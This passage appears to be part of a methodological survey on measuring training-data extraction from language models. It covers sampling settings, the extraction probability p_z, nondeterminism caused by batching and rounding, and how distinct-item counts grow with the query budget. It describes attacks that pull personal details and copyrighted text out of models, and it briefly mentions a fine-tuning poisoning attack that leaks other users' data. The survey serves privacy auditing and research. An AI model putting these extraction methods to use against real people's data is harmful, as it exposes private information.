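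Top-k involves a similar trade-off. A small k leaves less probability for wrong tokens, but it makes any passage containing a token outside the k most likely impossible to extract. When Hayes and colleagues varied k for Pythia 2.8B with p = 0.1, the extraction rate after a single query was about 1.5% at k = 2, higher than with greedy decoding or with k = 40 or 80. With more queries, the larger values of k gave higher rates than k = 2, so the best k depends on the number of queries.

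Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, measured how much such settings affect a targeted attack on GPT-Neo 1.3B. The attack completed 37.0% of prefixes correctly at temperature 1 and 48.9% at temperature 0.3. This gain, from changing the temperature alone, is larger than most new attack methods achieve over their predecessors.

### Variety in untargeted attacks

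A low temperature has a serious drawback in an untargeted attack. If every generation starts from the same empty prompt and the model nearly always outputs the most likely token, many of the 200,000 generations will be close copies of each other, and the distinct count will stop growing. A higher temperature produces more varied contexts, in which the model may output other people's details, but it also makes errors more likely in the middle of an address or number.

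Those errors affect longer items more. In the example where each correct token has a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.1, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 cuts the chance of completing a two-token item by 15%, a six-token item by 39% and a ten-token item by 57%.

Keum and colleagues report a pattern that roughly fits this. In the Enron data, email addresses average 9.9 tokens and phone numbers 6.3. Their attack on GPT-Neo found about the same number of email addresses at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.0. It did well on phone numbers at 1.0 but found relatively few at lower temperatures. For names, the best temperature was 1.4, as mentioned earlier.

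The result for names could also be due to guessing. At a higher temperature the model writes more different names, so more of them will match the list of training names by chance. A researcher who picks the temperature with the highest count without controlling for chance matches may be selecting for them.

To get both benefits, the Temp attack from the GPT-2 study starts at a high sampling temperature and lowers it as it generates text. Tiwari and Suh found some support for the idea that later tokens need less exploration. The last token was on average 5 to 10 times as probable as the first in four-token names, but only about 1.1 times as probable in 50-token passages. Lowering the temperature should therefore help more with completing a name than with reproducing a long passage.

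Temperature also affects extraction from diffusion language models, a newer kind of model that fills in masked tokens over several steps and needn't write from left to right. Wang and Asokan attacked such models and found that higher temperatures slightly reduced the share of Enron email addresses they recovered.

### Choosing settings fairly

A researcher who compares attacks can give them all the same sampling settings or tune each one separately. Either can be fair, but they answer different questions and can produce different winners. Here are invented counts for two attacks:

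| Temperature | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 480 | 400 |
| 1.0 | 510 | 470 |
| 1.4 | 430 | 540 |

When both attacks use a temperature of 1.0, attack A extracts 40 more items than attack B. When both use 1.4, B extracts 110 more than A. When each uses its best temperature, B extracts 30 more.

Using the same sampling settings for every attack isolates the effect of the prompts, since nothing else differs. It also takes less computation and leaves the researcher less room to favour an attack. But no common setting is neutral, and the choice of temperature may unintentionally determine which attack does better. An attack that uses a single prompt gets all its variety from sampling and may need a high temperature, whereas an attack with 20 different prompts already has some variety and may do better with a lower one.

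Tuning each attack is closer to what an auditor needs, because a real attacker would use good settings. But every attack has to be tuned with equal effort. If a researcher tries 50 configurations of her own attack and runs the others with the settings from their original papers, part of her attack's lead comes from the extra tuning.

How much a method appears to improve an attack depends on the baseline's settings. For example, Yu and colleagues report that combining predictions from several context lengths raised the share of prefixes completed from 19.5% to 47.4%, a 143% improvement. But in their temperature experiment, the baseline completed 37.0%, and lowering the temperature alone raised that to 48.9%, slightly more than the combined predictions achieved.

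Tuning also has to use separate data, because when counts vary by chance, the highest count from many trials is partly due to luck. If ten settings are equally good and the researcher runs each once, the highest count will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the true value. Rerunning the chosen setting on a model or set of items that played no part in the choice removes this bias.

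Yu and colleagues ran an automatic search of up to 1,000 rounds over five sampling settings. The settings it found scored 49.4%, against 48.8% for settings they had chosen by hand. That is a difference of six passages out of the 1,000 tested, and a search that long could easily produce it by luck if it were scored on the same passages.

In *Private Investigator*, Keum and colleagues used the same temperature in all six attack settings for each kind of item. For names, this was the best temperature for every attack. For email addresses and phone numbers, they chose it based on the results of their own attack on GPT-Neo models fine-tuned on Enron and TREC. These models also appear in the main comparison. On the same models, they tuned a constant that controls how strongly their attack favours prompts whose items have had high probability so far. The baselines have no equivalent constant.

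With its selection rule, Pre recovered 2,513 email addresses from GPT-Neo on Enron, compared with 2,477 for Top-K. When the researchers used the 20 prompts equally often instead, Pre recovered only 2,415. Pre's lead of 36 therefore depends on the selection rule, which includes a constant that the researchers chose by counting true items on the target itself, something a real attacker couldn't do.

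They could easily have fixed this by choosing the temperature and the constant for the Enron model on the TREC model, and vice versa, as they did for the surrogate in the Fine setting. They would also have needed to try an equal number of settings for each baseline.

For most comparisons, it is probably best to tune each attack with equal effort on separate data and also report results at one common setting. If the same attack wins both ways, the choice of settings doesn't explain its lead. Testing more temperatures takes almost no extra compute in targeted attacks on open models, because p_z at every temperature can be calculated from saved logits, whereas untargeted attacks need another full run for each new temperature.

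### The case for greedy decoding

Greedy decoding remains the most common choice, for good reasons. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a framework for privacy audits, points out that it makes the measure deterministic and reproducible for a fixed prompt. In practice, greedy output can still vary between machines. Greedy decoding requires no choice of temperature, n or p. It also needs only the model's text, so it works on services that hide token probabilities but let users turn the randomness off. A developer can repeat the same test on a new model to see whether it leaks more than the last one, and compare the result with years of published rates.

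In their work on quantifying memorization, Carlini and colleagues also argued that random sampling works against extraction because it is designed to produce novel text. This is mostly right for an attacker with a single query, but the results of Hayes and colleagues and of Tiwari and Suh show that it no longer holds after a few more queries.

For an open model, calculating p_z takes no more computation than greedy decoding, so saving computation isn't a reason to prefer greedy decoding. A researcher with access to the logits can report both results from the same teacher-forced pass, because greedy decoding succeeds exactly when every suffix token is the model's top choice.

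### Limits of the measure

To calculate p_z, a researcher needs the model's token probabilities and the exact target text. Many commercial services don't provide the probabilities. Without them, she can estimate p_z by sampling and counting matches, but this takes many samples when matches are rare. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* calculates that when p_z is 1%, a 95% chance of seeing at least one match takes about 300 samples. When p_z is 0.1%, a reliable estimate takes around 100,000 samples, which would yield about 100 matches and a standard error of roughly 10% of the estimate.

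Because p_z requires a known target, it measures risk from the point of view of someone who holds the training data. A real attacker sees 14 continuations and has to work out which, if any, is genuine. Hayes and colleagues note that the attacker may be able to check a credit card number elsewhere. A home address or a private remark is often harder to check.

p_z also does not directly describe an untargeted attack. It is the probability of one continuation given one prompt, whereas an email address can appear anywhere in a long generation and after countless different texts. A single pass through the model cannot add up the probabilities of all these possibilities.

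p_z counts only exact copies. Allowing for small errors means adding the probabilities of every acceptable variant, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* avoids computing them all by using beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. The researchers keep 20, then add up the probabilities of the finished texts that are within five token edits of the target. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of generating a text that close to the target, and computing it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

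On Wikipedia passages, the extraction rates for OLMo 2 32B were:

| Decoding | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic, p_z of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Greedy decoding with a tolerance for errors finds more than the probabilistic measure without one, so requiring exact matches misses at least as much here as using greedy decoding does. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages fell below the 0.1% threshold for exact matches but above it for near matches, often because of trivial details such as a space after a dash. But Tiwari and Suh found that for at least 85% of four-token names, allowing one or two wrong tokens didn't make extraction any more likely under top-k sampling, since a model that gets one part of a name wrong rarely gets the rest right.

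Beam search also shows that a text with a low p_z isn't necessarily safe from extraction. Sampling the text may take thousands of attempts according to the formula, but an attacker who can see token probabilities can use beam search to find a near-exact copy with about as much work as drawing 20 samples. The formula's query counts apply to an attacker who samples with the stated settings, and a cleverer attacker may need far fewer queries.

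### How recent work uses it

Researchers have adopted the measure quickly, mostly to compare models and documents rather than attacks. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists (n, p)-discoverable extraction among the established definitions of memorization. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that don't generate text from left to right, by multiplying together the probabilities of the tokens, each taken at the step where the model fills that token in.

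The largest application so far is *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, which covers 200 books and 14 models. The researchers took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, used the first 50 tokens as the prefix and calculated p_z for the other 50, with k = 40 and temperature 1. They counted a passage as extracted if p_z was at least 0.1%.

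*The Great Gatsby* alone gives about 27,000 overlapping passages. Estimating each probability from 100,000 samples would take 2.7 billion generations per model, whereas the direct calculation takes 27,000 passes. For one quotation from the novel, p_z was highest in the 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, at 35.2%, so a user would need fewer than three attempts on average to extract it. Most models had memorized little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. When prompted with the opening words of the *Harry Potter* book, it wrote out a nearly perfect copy.

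Courts may care how often a model reproduces a text, as well as whether it can. The researchers suggest that the practical risk may be limited if it takes thousands of prompts to produce a work once. However, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) stresses that a failed extraction doesn't rule out memorization.

Cooper and colleagues have since separated the two questions. They treat a p_z as evidence of memorization if it is higher than any in a control book by the same author, such as the recent *Hunger Games* novel mentioned earlier. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

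But an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ queries for a 95% chance of producing a passage with a p_z of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand queries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it passes the memorization threshold and an attacker can almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries. With a limit of 100,000 queries per passage, this definition reduces the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that counts as memorized from 68.5% to the 12.3% mentioned earlier.

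## Seeds, batch sizes and numerical nondeterminism

An extraction probability describes what happens on average over many attempts. Researchers may also want to reproduce the generations from a single run token for token, which is called exact replay. They usually publish the seed to make this possible, but that often isn't enough, for two separate reasons. Both involve the batch size, which is the number of texts a model processes at the same time.

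### What a seed fixes

A seed determines the sequence of random numbers the generator produces. The output also depends on which text each number is used to sample and on the probabilities the model computes.

Suppose a model gives "Smith" a probability of 60% and "Jones" 40%. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "Smith" if the number is below 0.6. If it draws 0.35 for this text, it picks "Smith". If it uses the 0.35 for a different text and draws 0.81 for this one, it picks "Jones".

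A tiny change in the probability matters much less often. If rounding moves it from 60.00% to 60.01%, the name changes only when the random number falls between 0.6000 and 0.6001.

Greedy decoding draws no random numbers, so the seed has no effect on it. If greedy output varies, the cause must be the arithmetic or a change to the model or prompt.

### Random numbers shared by a batch

The chips that run language models (GPUs) work most efficiently on many texts at once. In a simple program, one random generator serves the whole batch. At each step it draws one number for the first text, one for the second and so on, then moves on to the next token. The batch size therefore decides which numbers each text gets. With 256-token texts and random numbers r1, r2, r3 and so on, the first three tokens of each text use these:

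| Text | Batches of 2 | Batches of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | r1, r3, r5 | r1, r5, r9 |
| Second | r2, r4, r6 | r2, r6, r10 |
| Third | r513, r515, r517 | r3, r7, r11 |

Real programs distribute the numbers in more complicated ways but have the same problem. SGLang is an inference engine, a program that runs a model for many requests at once. LMSYS's 2025 post *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes the standard sampling function of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as "inherently nondeterministic under batching".

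SGLang solves this by letting each request have its own seed. The engine adds random noise to every token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The noise, known as Gumbel noise, is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, the engine picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The engine calculates the noise from the request's seed with a hash function, a fixed formula whose results look random, so the other texts in the batch don't influence the draw.

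If all 200,000 generations in an untargeted attack start from the same empty prompt and use the same per-request seed, they will all be identical. The researcher should give each request a different seed, such as its number in the run.

Changing the batch size in a program with a shared generator has the same effect as choosing a new seed. The individual texts change but the expected count doesn't, so no attack is favoured. Two people who run the code from *Private Investigator*, which has an adjustable batch size, can therefore use the same seed and still get different texts.

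### Rounding and the order of additions

Per-request seeds don't solve the second problem, which affects greedy decoding too. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. As a result, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Here is a sum on an imaginary computer that keeps three significant digits:

- (10.0 + 0.04) + 0.04 = 10.0, because 10.04 rounds down to 10.0 both times.
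- 10.0 + (0.04 + 0.04) = 10.1, because 10.08 rounds up.

Floating-point addition on a computer is not associative, meaning that the result can depend on how the numbers are grouped. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The post also adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results, although the exact total is zero.

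The size of these errors depends on the number format. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, compare three common ones:

| Format | Total bits | Bits for the digits | 1.00012 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 1.00012004 |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 1.0 |
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 1.0 |

BF16 is the coarsest of the three, and many people use it to run language models because it takes half the memory of FP32.

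A small numerical error can change which token greedy decoding picks when two tokens have almost the same probability. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model in BF16 gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. When they ran the same model on the same question in a different configuration, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead.

BF16 is so coarse that rounding could explain the gap in the first case. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. A token whose logit is 0.125 higher than another's is about 13% more probable, which is the ratio of 49.75% to 43.91%, so a single rounding step probably changed the word.

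### Batch invariance

A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order always makes the same rounding errors, so rounding alone doesn't explain why outputs vary. For language models, Thinking Machines Lab argues against the common explanation that outputs vary because a GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives identical results every time, and generating text normally involves no operation in which the finishing order matters.

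According to the post, the cause is instead the batch size. Computing a logit involves sums of thousands of terms. When a batch contains many texts, the GPU can assign each sum to one core, which adds the terms in a fixed order. When the batch is small, this would leave cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. The rounding differs because the same terms are grouped differently.

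A computation is batch-invariant if the result for one text doesn't depend on how many other texts the model processes with it. Most inference software lacks this property. On a public service, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment, so each user sees variation that appears random.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Later near-ties split the answers further.

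The researchers then replaced the three kinds of operation that involve long sums with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. With these versions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### How often greedy output changes

Yuan and colleagues tested how far such differences affect benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, made up of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. This table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems:

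| Test and format | DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 7B) | DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 8B) | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, BF16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| AIME, FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
| AIME, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500, BF16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MATH500, FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MATH500, FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

The AIME figures look dramatic partly because that test has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. The two DeepSeek models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to hit a near-tie.

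Accuracy scores don't reflect most of the variation in the text. For the first model on MATH500, more than 90% of the answers differed between configurations in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32, although accuracy in BF16 varied by only about a point. A model can word a solution differently and still get the right answer, but an extraction attack that requires a verbatim match fails if the wording changes.

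Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU to examine why some outputs change and others don't. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different texts, depending on the model and task. Repeated runs within one format were identical, and all the outputs agreed when both runs used FP32, so rounding must have caused the differences.

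Du and colleagues also state exactly when a flip occurs. Let w be the most probable token, v a rival, z their logits in the first format, and Δz the change in each logit when the format changes. The rival overtakes w if

Δz(v) − Δz(w) > z(w) − z(v)

A rival token overtakes the top-ranked one only if the change in its favour is larger than its original deficit. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, a typical logit changed by about 0.026, so the difference between two logits typically changed by about 0.037. If only two tokens are plausible, a gap of 0.037 corresponds to probabilities of 50.9% and 49.1%.

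The measured gaps fit this explanation. Of 100 mathematics prompts, 59 gave different texts in the two formats. For 30 of those 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point where the texts diverged. For the prompts whose texts matched, the median gap between the top two tokens was about 5.9, which makes the top token several hundred times as probable as the second. The rounding errors inside the model were about the same size in both groups.

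Changing only how a program groups its prompts can have a similar effect. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compares greedy outputs of up to 128 tokens for 150 prompts. Running the prompts in batches of four, with filler tokens to make them equally long, changed 104 outputs compared with running each prompt alone. Adding filler tokens without batching changed 102. An identical rerun changed none of the 60 outputs tested.

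*Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models that generate images. Exact reruns gave identical images, but for most models a different batch changed nearly every image, even with the same prompt and seed.

### Hosted models

Someone who runs a model on their own machine can keep the batches, GPU and software the same, but someone who attacks a hosted model can't. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models on eight tasks, ten times each, with settings that should have made the output deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and none of the models consistently repeated its outputs. They couldn't see inside the services, but they suggest that one cause may be the way providers batch different users' requests together.

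Some hosted models accept a seed, but setting one doesn't guarantee identical output either. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's service with fixed seeds over thousands of completions and found rare differences, concentrated at a small number of token positions.

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which adds another source of variation. Each token passes through only some of the model's parts, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) explains that an expert may have limited capacity, so the experts available to one user's token can depend on what other users have sent. This can change the result more than rounding error does.

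A greedy query to a hosted model can give different results on different runs, even though greedy decoding involves no random sampling. If an attack extracts a passage once, an auditor should repeat the query and report how often it succeeds. Providers can also change their hardware or number format without notice. An auditor comparing two attacks should therefore alternate between them, so that any such change affects both.

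### The cost of deterministic modes

SGLang and vLLM, another popular engine, now offer batch-invariant computation. This slows them down because they can no longer use the fastest way to split each sum. Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 55 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts, compared with 26 seconds without batch invariance. An improved version took 42 seconds.

LMSYS later reported that deterministic mode slowed SGLang by an average of 34% with the two faster of its three options, and by 24% to 55% in individual tests across all three. In one test, 50 trials of the same prompt in varying batches gave 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. At the time, deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, and running a model across more than two GPUs could still change the output.

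The slowdown is greater on a shared server where only some users need repeatable output. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of 11 simultaneous requests required determinism, but the whole batch had to use the slower method, and throughput fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second. The paper's own system generates text the fast way, then checks it and redoes any part that doesn't match the reproducible result.

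*CoRun* (2026) describes a faster approach for servers where every request needs determinism. It adds filler so that the GPU always processes batches of the same shape, which keeps the software from changing the order of additions. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant computation.

Another option is to calculate in FP32, which makes near-ties much less likely to flip but roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of its outputs differed between configurations.

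None of these methods guarantees the same output on every machine. *DiFR* notes that batch-invariant computation gives identical results only when the hardware and software stay the same. For an attack on an open model, running the prompts in the same batches and in the same order on the same machine is often enough. A deterministic mode is more useful when an engine forms its batches dynamically, or when a second researcher has the same type of GPU but needs smaller batches.

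### Greedy extraction and near-ties

No published study seems to have measured how extraction counts change with batch size. The effect can only be inferred from the experiments on ordinary text and from a few attempts to reproduce lists of memorized passages.

In a 50-token verbatim test, one changed token turns a success into a failure. In the *Vega-Fafnir* experiment, half of the 104 changed outputs had changed by about the 44th token, so roughly a third of all prompts would have given a different 50-token output.

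Memorized passages should be much more stable than that, because the model usually gives a high probability to every correct token. If the correct token has a probability of 60%, no other token can have more than 40%, so the gap between their logits is at least 0.41. This is eleven times the typical change that Du and colleagues measured between BF16 and FP16. The fragile passages are those with a near-tie at one or more tokens, and these are borderline cases for greedy extraction anyway.

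For example, suppose 49 tokens in a passage have a probability of 99% each and one has 50.5%, with its only alternative at 49.5%. If a small rounding difference swaps those last two probabilities, greedy decoding no longer extracts the passage, but the extraction probability, p_z, only falls from 31% to 30%. p_z is therefore much less sensitive to rounding than the yes-or-no result from greedy decoding.

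The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from work on the Pythia models. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) published lists of the training sequences each model had memorized. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, greedily produced the next 32 exactly. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) sampled sequences from these lists and couldn't reproduce around 10–20% of them. Only a small fraction of tokens were wrong, so they suspect small numerical differences between their hardware and software and those of the original study.

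Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, ran a similar test, and the results cast some doubt on this explanation. These are the shares of listed sequences that three Pythia models reproduced:

| Model | FP32 | FP16 | 4-bit (NF4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 75.6% | 74.6% | 29.4% |
| 410 million parameters | 83.4% | 82.2% | 22.8% |
| 1 billion parameters | not tested | 83.0% | 59.6% |

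Even in FP32, 17% to 24% of the listed sequences were missing, and switching to FP16 changed that share by only about one percentage point. If rounding were responsible for most of the missing sequences, the switch should probably have had a larger effect. Some other difference, perhaps in the software or in how the researchers prepared the sequences, may explain the rest.

The missing sequences also don't show that the overall extraction rate fell. The lists contain only sequences that were extracted in one particular run, so retesting them misses any that narrowly failed the first time and would succeed the second. To measure the change in the overall rate, a researcher would have to retest the failures as well.

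A total can stay nearly the same even when many individual results change. When Du and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B 100 mathematics problems, it solved 27 in one format and 28 in the other, but 9 were solved only in the first format and 10 only in the second. Similarly, greedy extraction could recover about the same number of passages each time but a different set of them.

A researcher with access to the logits can find the fragile passages without rerunning the attack. For each passage, she subtracts the highest competing logit from the correct token's logit at every position and records the smallest difference. If that difference is close to zero, whether positive or negative, a different batch size could reverse the result. She could then report, for example, that the attack extracted 130 passages, 6 of them by a margin of less than 0.1. If two attacks differ by only five passages, those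 six could change which one ranks higher.

Sasi's 4-bit results show a systematic effect that repeating the run and averaging doesn't correct. Storing the weights with so few bits changes the model itself and removes memorized text. Comparisons should therefore run all attacks against the target in the same number format, and a rate measured on a compressed copy of a model is weak evidence of the original's rate.

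### Random sampling and exact replay

Under random sampling, a near-tie between tokens doesn't amplify rounding errors. If rounding moves a token's probability from 50.5% to 49.5%, the model picks the token almost as often as before. Rounding slightly raises some passages' extraction probabilities and lowers others', and these changes should mostly cancel in the expected count if the errors are small and don't consistently favour one kind of text. This too is an inference, since nobody seems to have tested it on extraction counts.

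Replaying a run exactly is much harder. Suppose, for illustration, that rounding changes one in every thousand sampled tokens. A generation of 256 tokens has a 23% chance of at least one changed token, so in a run of 200,000 generations, about 45,000 would differ from the original, even with the right seed for every request. Once a token changes, the rest of that generation is effectively a new random sample.

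The benchmark results are compatible with this. Yuan and colleagues also ran their models at temperature 0.7, with six combinations of batch size and GPU count. On MATH500, with four answers to each of the 500 problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the combinations was between 0.3 and 0.6 points in BF16. They describe this as a source of variance beyond the intended randomness. But sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points in the accuracy of 2,000 fresh answers, so the spread is no larger than a change of seed could produce.

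If so, a researcher who repeats an attack with several seeds needn't add a separate allowance for rounding, because the differences between her runs already include it. She does need to vary the seed, because running the attack twice on the same machine with the same seed and batches may give exactly the same count. That would confirm that the program is repeatable, but not show how much the count would vary with different random numbers.

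Exact replay is still useful for finding bugs, or for checking that a published count came from the published code. A simpler way to allow such checks is to save the generations. The text of a 51-million-token run takes well under a gigabyte. Anyone with the file and the list of training items can repeat the count, or apply a stricter matching rule, without a GPU. However, the file may contain real people's private details, so researchers may have to restrict access to it.

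## Distinct counts and the query budget

A file of saved generations also shows how an attack's distinct count grew during the run. The count never falls, but its growth usually slows as the run continues. A figure such as 2,513 email addresses is therefore hard to interpret without the number of generations that produced it, and the ranking of two attacks may change with the query budget.

### The expected count

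Suppose an attack generates every text independently and in the same way, and let p_i be the chance that one generated text contains item i. Unlike the extraction probability p_z, p_i covers every place in the text where the item could appear. If the attack uses several prompts, p_i is the average over them, weighted by how often the attack uses each one.

As with repeated queries for a single passage, the attack finds item i at least once in n generations with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)ⁿ. The expected distinct count D(n) is the sum of these probabilities over all items in the training data:

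E[D(n)] = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − p_i)ⁿ]

This holds even if some items tend to appear together, such as two addresses from the same memorized email, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

The curve flattens because each new generation is more likely to repeat items the attack already has. One more generation adds item i only if it contains the item and all n earlier ones missed it. The expected gain is therefore

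Σᵢ p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ

Every term in this sum shrinks as n grows, but the terms for common items shrink much faster. After 1,000 generations, the attack has almost certainly found an item with a p_i of 1%, so that item adds almost nothing to the expected gain. An item with a p_i of one in a million still adds nearly one millionth. The start of the curve therefore depends mostly on the common items, and the later part depends mostly on how many rare items there are.

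*Private Investigator* doesn't quite fit this formula because the attack chooses its prompts based on the output of earlier rounds, which changes p_i during the run.

### How a ranking reverses

Suppose attack A can reach 100 items, each with a probability of 0.01 per generation, and attack B can reach 1,000 items, each with a probability of 0.0005. The formula gives these expected counts:

| Generations | Attack A | Attack B |
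|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 63 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 394 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 993 |

Which attack finds more distinct items depends on the query budget. Attack A initially finds one new item per generation, while B finds one every two generations, but B overtakes A after about 170 generations. A is ahead by about 30% at 100 generations, and by 1,000 B has found almost four times as many items as A.

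Nasr and colleagues saw this kind of reversal between two models under the same attack. After a billion tokens, Pythia 1.4B had produced 811,384 distinct memorized strings and GPT-Neo 6B had produced 591,475. But Pythia's count leveled off sooner, and after several hundred billion tokens GPT-Neo's was higher.

Plotting distinct strings against the amount of memorized text each model had produced, rather than its total output, showed why. On that plot, GPT-Neo was ahead from the start. It produced memorized text less often than Pythia, but that text was more often new.

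Researchers should therefore report the whole curve, or at least the counts at several budgets. This takes no extra generations, because anyone who has run an attack for 200,000 generations can also count what it had found after 2,000 or 20,000. If the attack's prompts don't depend on earlier results, the order of the generations is arbitrary, and averaging over many random orders gives a smoother curve. Only the original order makes sense for an attack like *Private Investigator*, whose prompts do depend on earlier results.

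*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares attacks at several query budgets. In one attack, the attacker adds poisoned examples to a model's fine-tuning data so that the model later reveals other people's contributions. With 100 poisoned examples, this attack recovered more than a rival method at each budget tested. Its recovery rate kept rising with the budget, reaching 19.31% of the original instructions at 1,000 generations per topic, ten times the paper's usual budget.

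### One million generations

Keum and colleagues also extended three attacks on GPT-Neo fine-tuned on Enron from 200,000 to one million generations. The attacks were their own in its Pre setting, Top-K and the empty prompt. The number of email addresses extracted levelled off for all three. Pre reached about 4,000, more than the other two at the same budget.

This is some evidence that Pre's lead on this model doesn't depend on the choice of 200,000 generations. But the test covers only one model and one kind of item, and it leaves out the Temp and Internet baselines.

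The levelling off also doesn't mean that the attack had found nearly everything it could. It found about 12.6 new addresses per thousand texts in the first 200,000 generations, and still averaged about 1.9 in the next 800,000. The 4,000 addresses are only 5% of those in the training portion. A curve with no ceiling, rising by 22% with every doubling of the budget, would pass through both published points.

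### Predicting the next new item

How often an attack found each item suggests how fast its count of distinct items is still growing. If most items turned up only once, more queries would probably find many new ones, but if nearly all turned up several times, the attack has few left to find.

The Good-Turing estimator turns this clue into a number. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the estimator to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who was reporting on wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Scientists have long used similar reasoning to estimate what a sample has missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives two well-known examples: the number of animal species missing from a collection, and the number of words Shakespeare knew but never used, estimated at 35,000 or more.

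In its original form, the estimator applies to a series of draws that each produce one item. The chance that the next draw is new is roughly the share of draws so far whose item has occurred exactly once. Suppose a model has produced memorized passages 1,000 times, with 600 passages occurring once and another 100 occurring four times each. The estimated chance that the next passage is new is 600/1,000, or 60%. An easy mistake is to divide by the 700 distinct passages, which gives 86%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the estimator to facts that appear only once in a model's training data, cites a guarantee that the estimator's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of draws.

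A generation may contain several items or none, so for an extraction attack it is better to estimate the number of new items per generation. The expected number of items that appear in exactly one of n generations is

n × Σᵢ p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing by n gives the expected gain from the n-th generation, which nearly equals the gain from the next one. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, gives the matching identity for single draws and notes that it is exact on average.

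In the example with attacks A and B, this would show early that B will overtake A. After 100 generations, about 37 of A's 63 items and about 48 of B's 49 should have appeared exactly once. The estimated gains are 0.37 new items per generation for A and 0.48 for B. So A is still ahead, but B's count is growing faster.

If a researcher reports the number of items found in exactly one generation alongside the distinct count, readers can see how many items the attack has found and estimate how fast it is still finding new ones.

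### Extrapolating to total memorization

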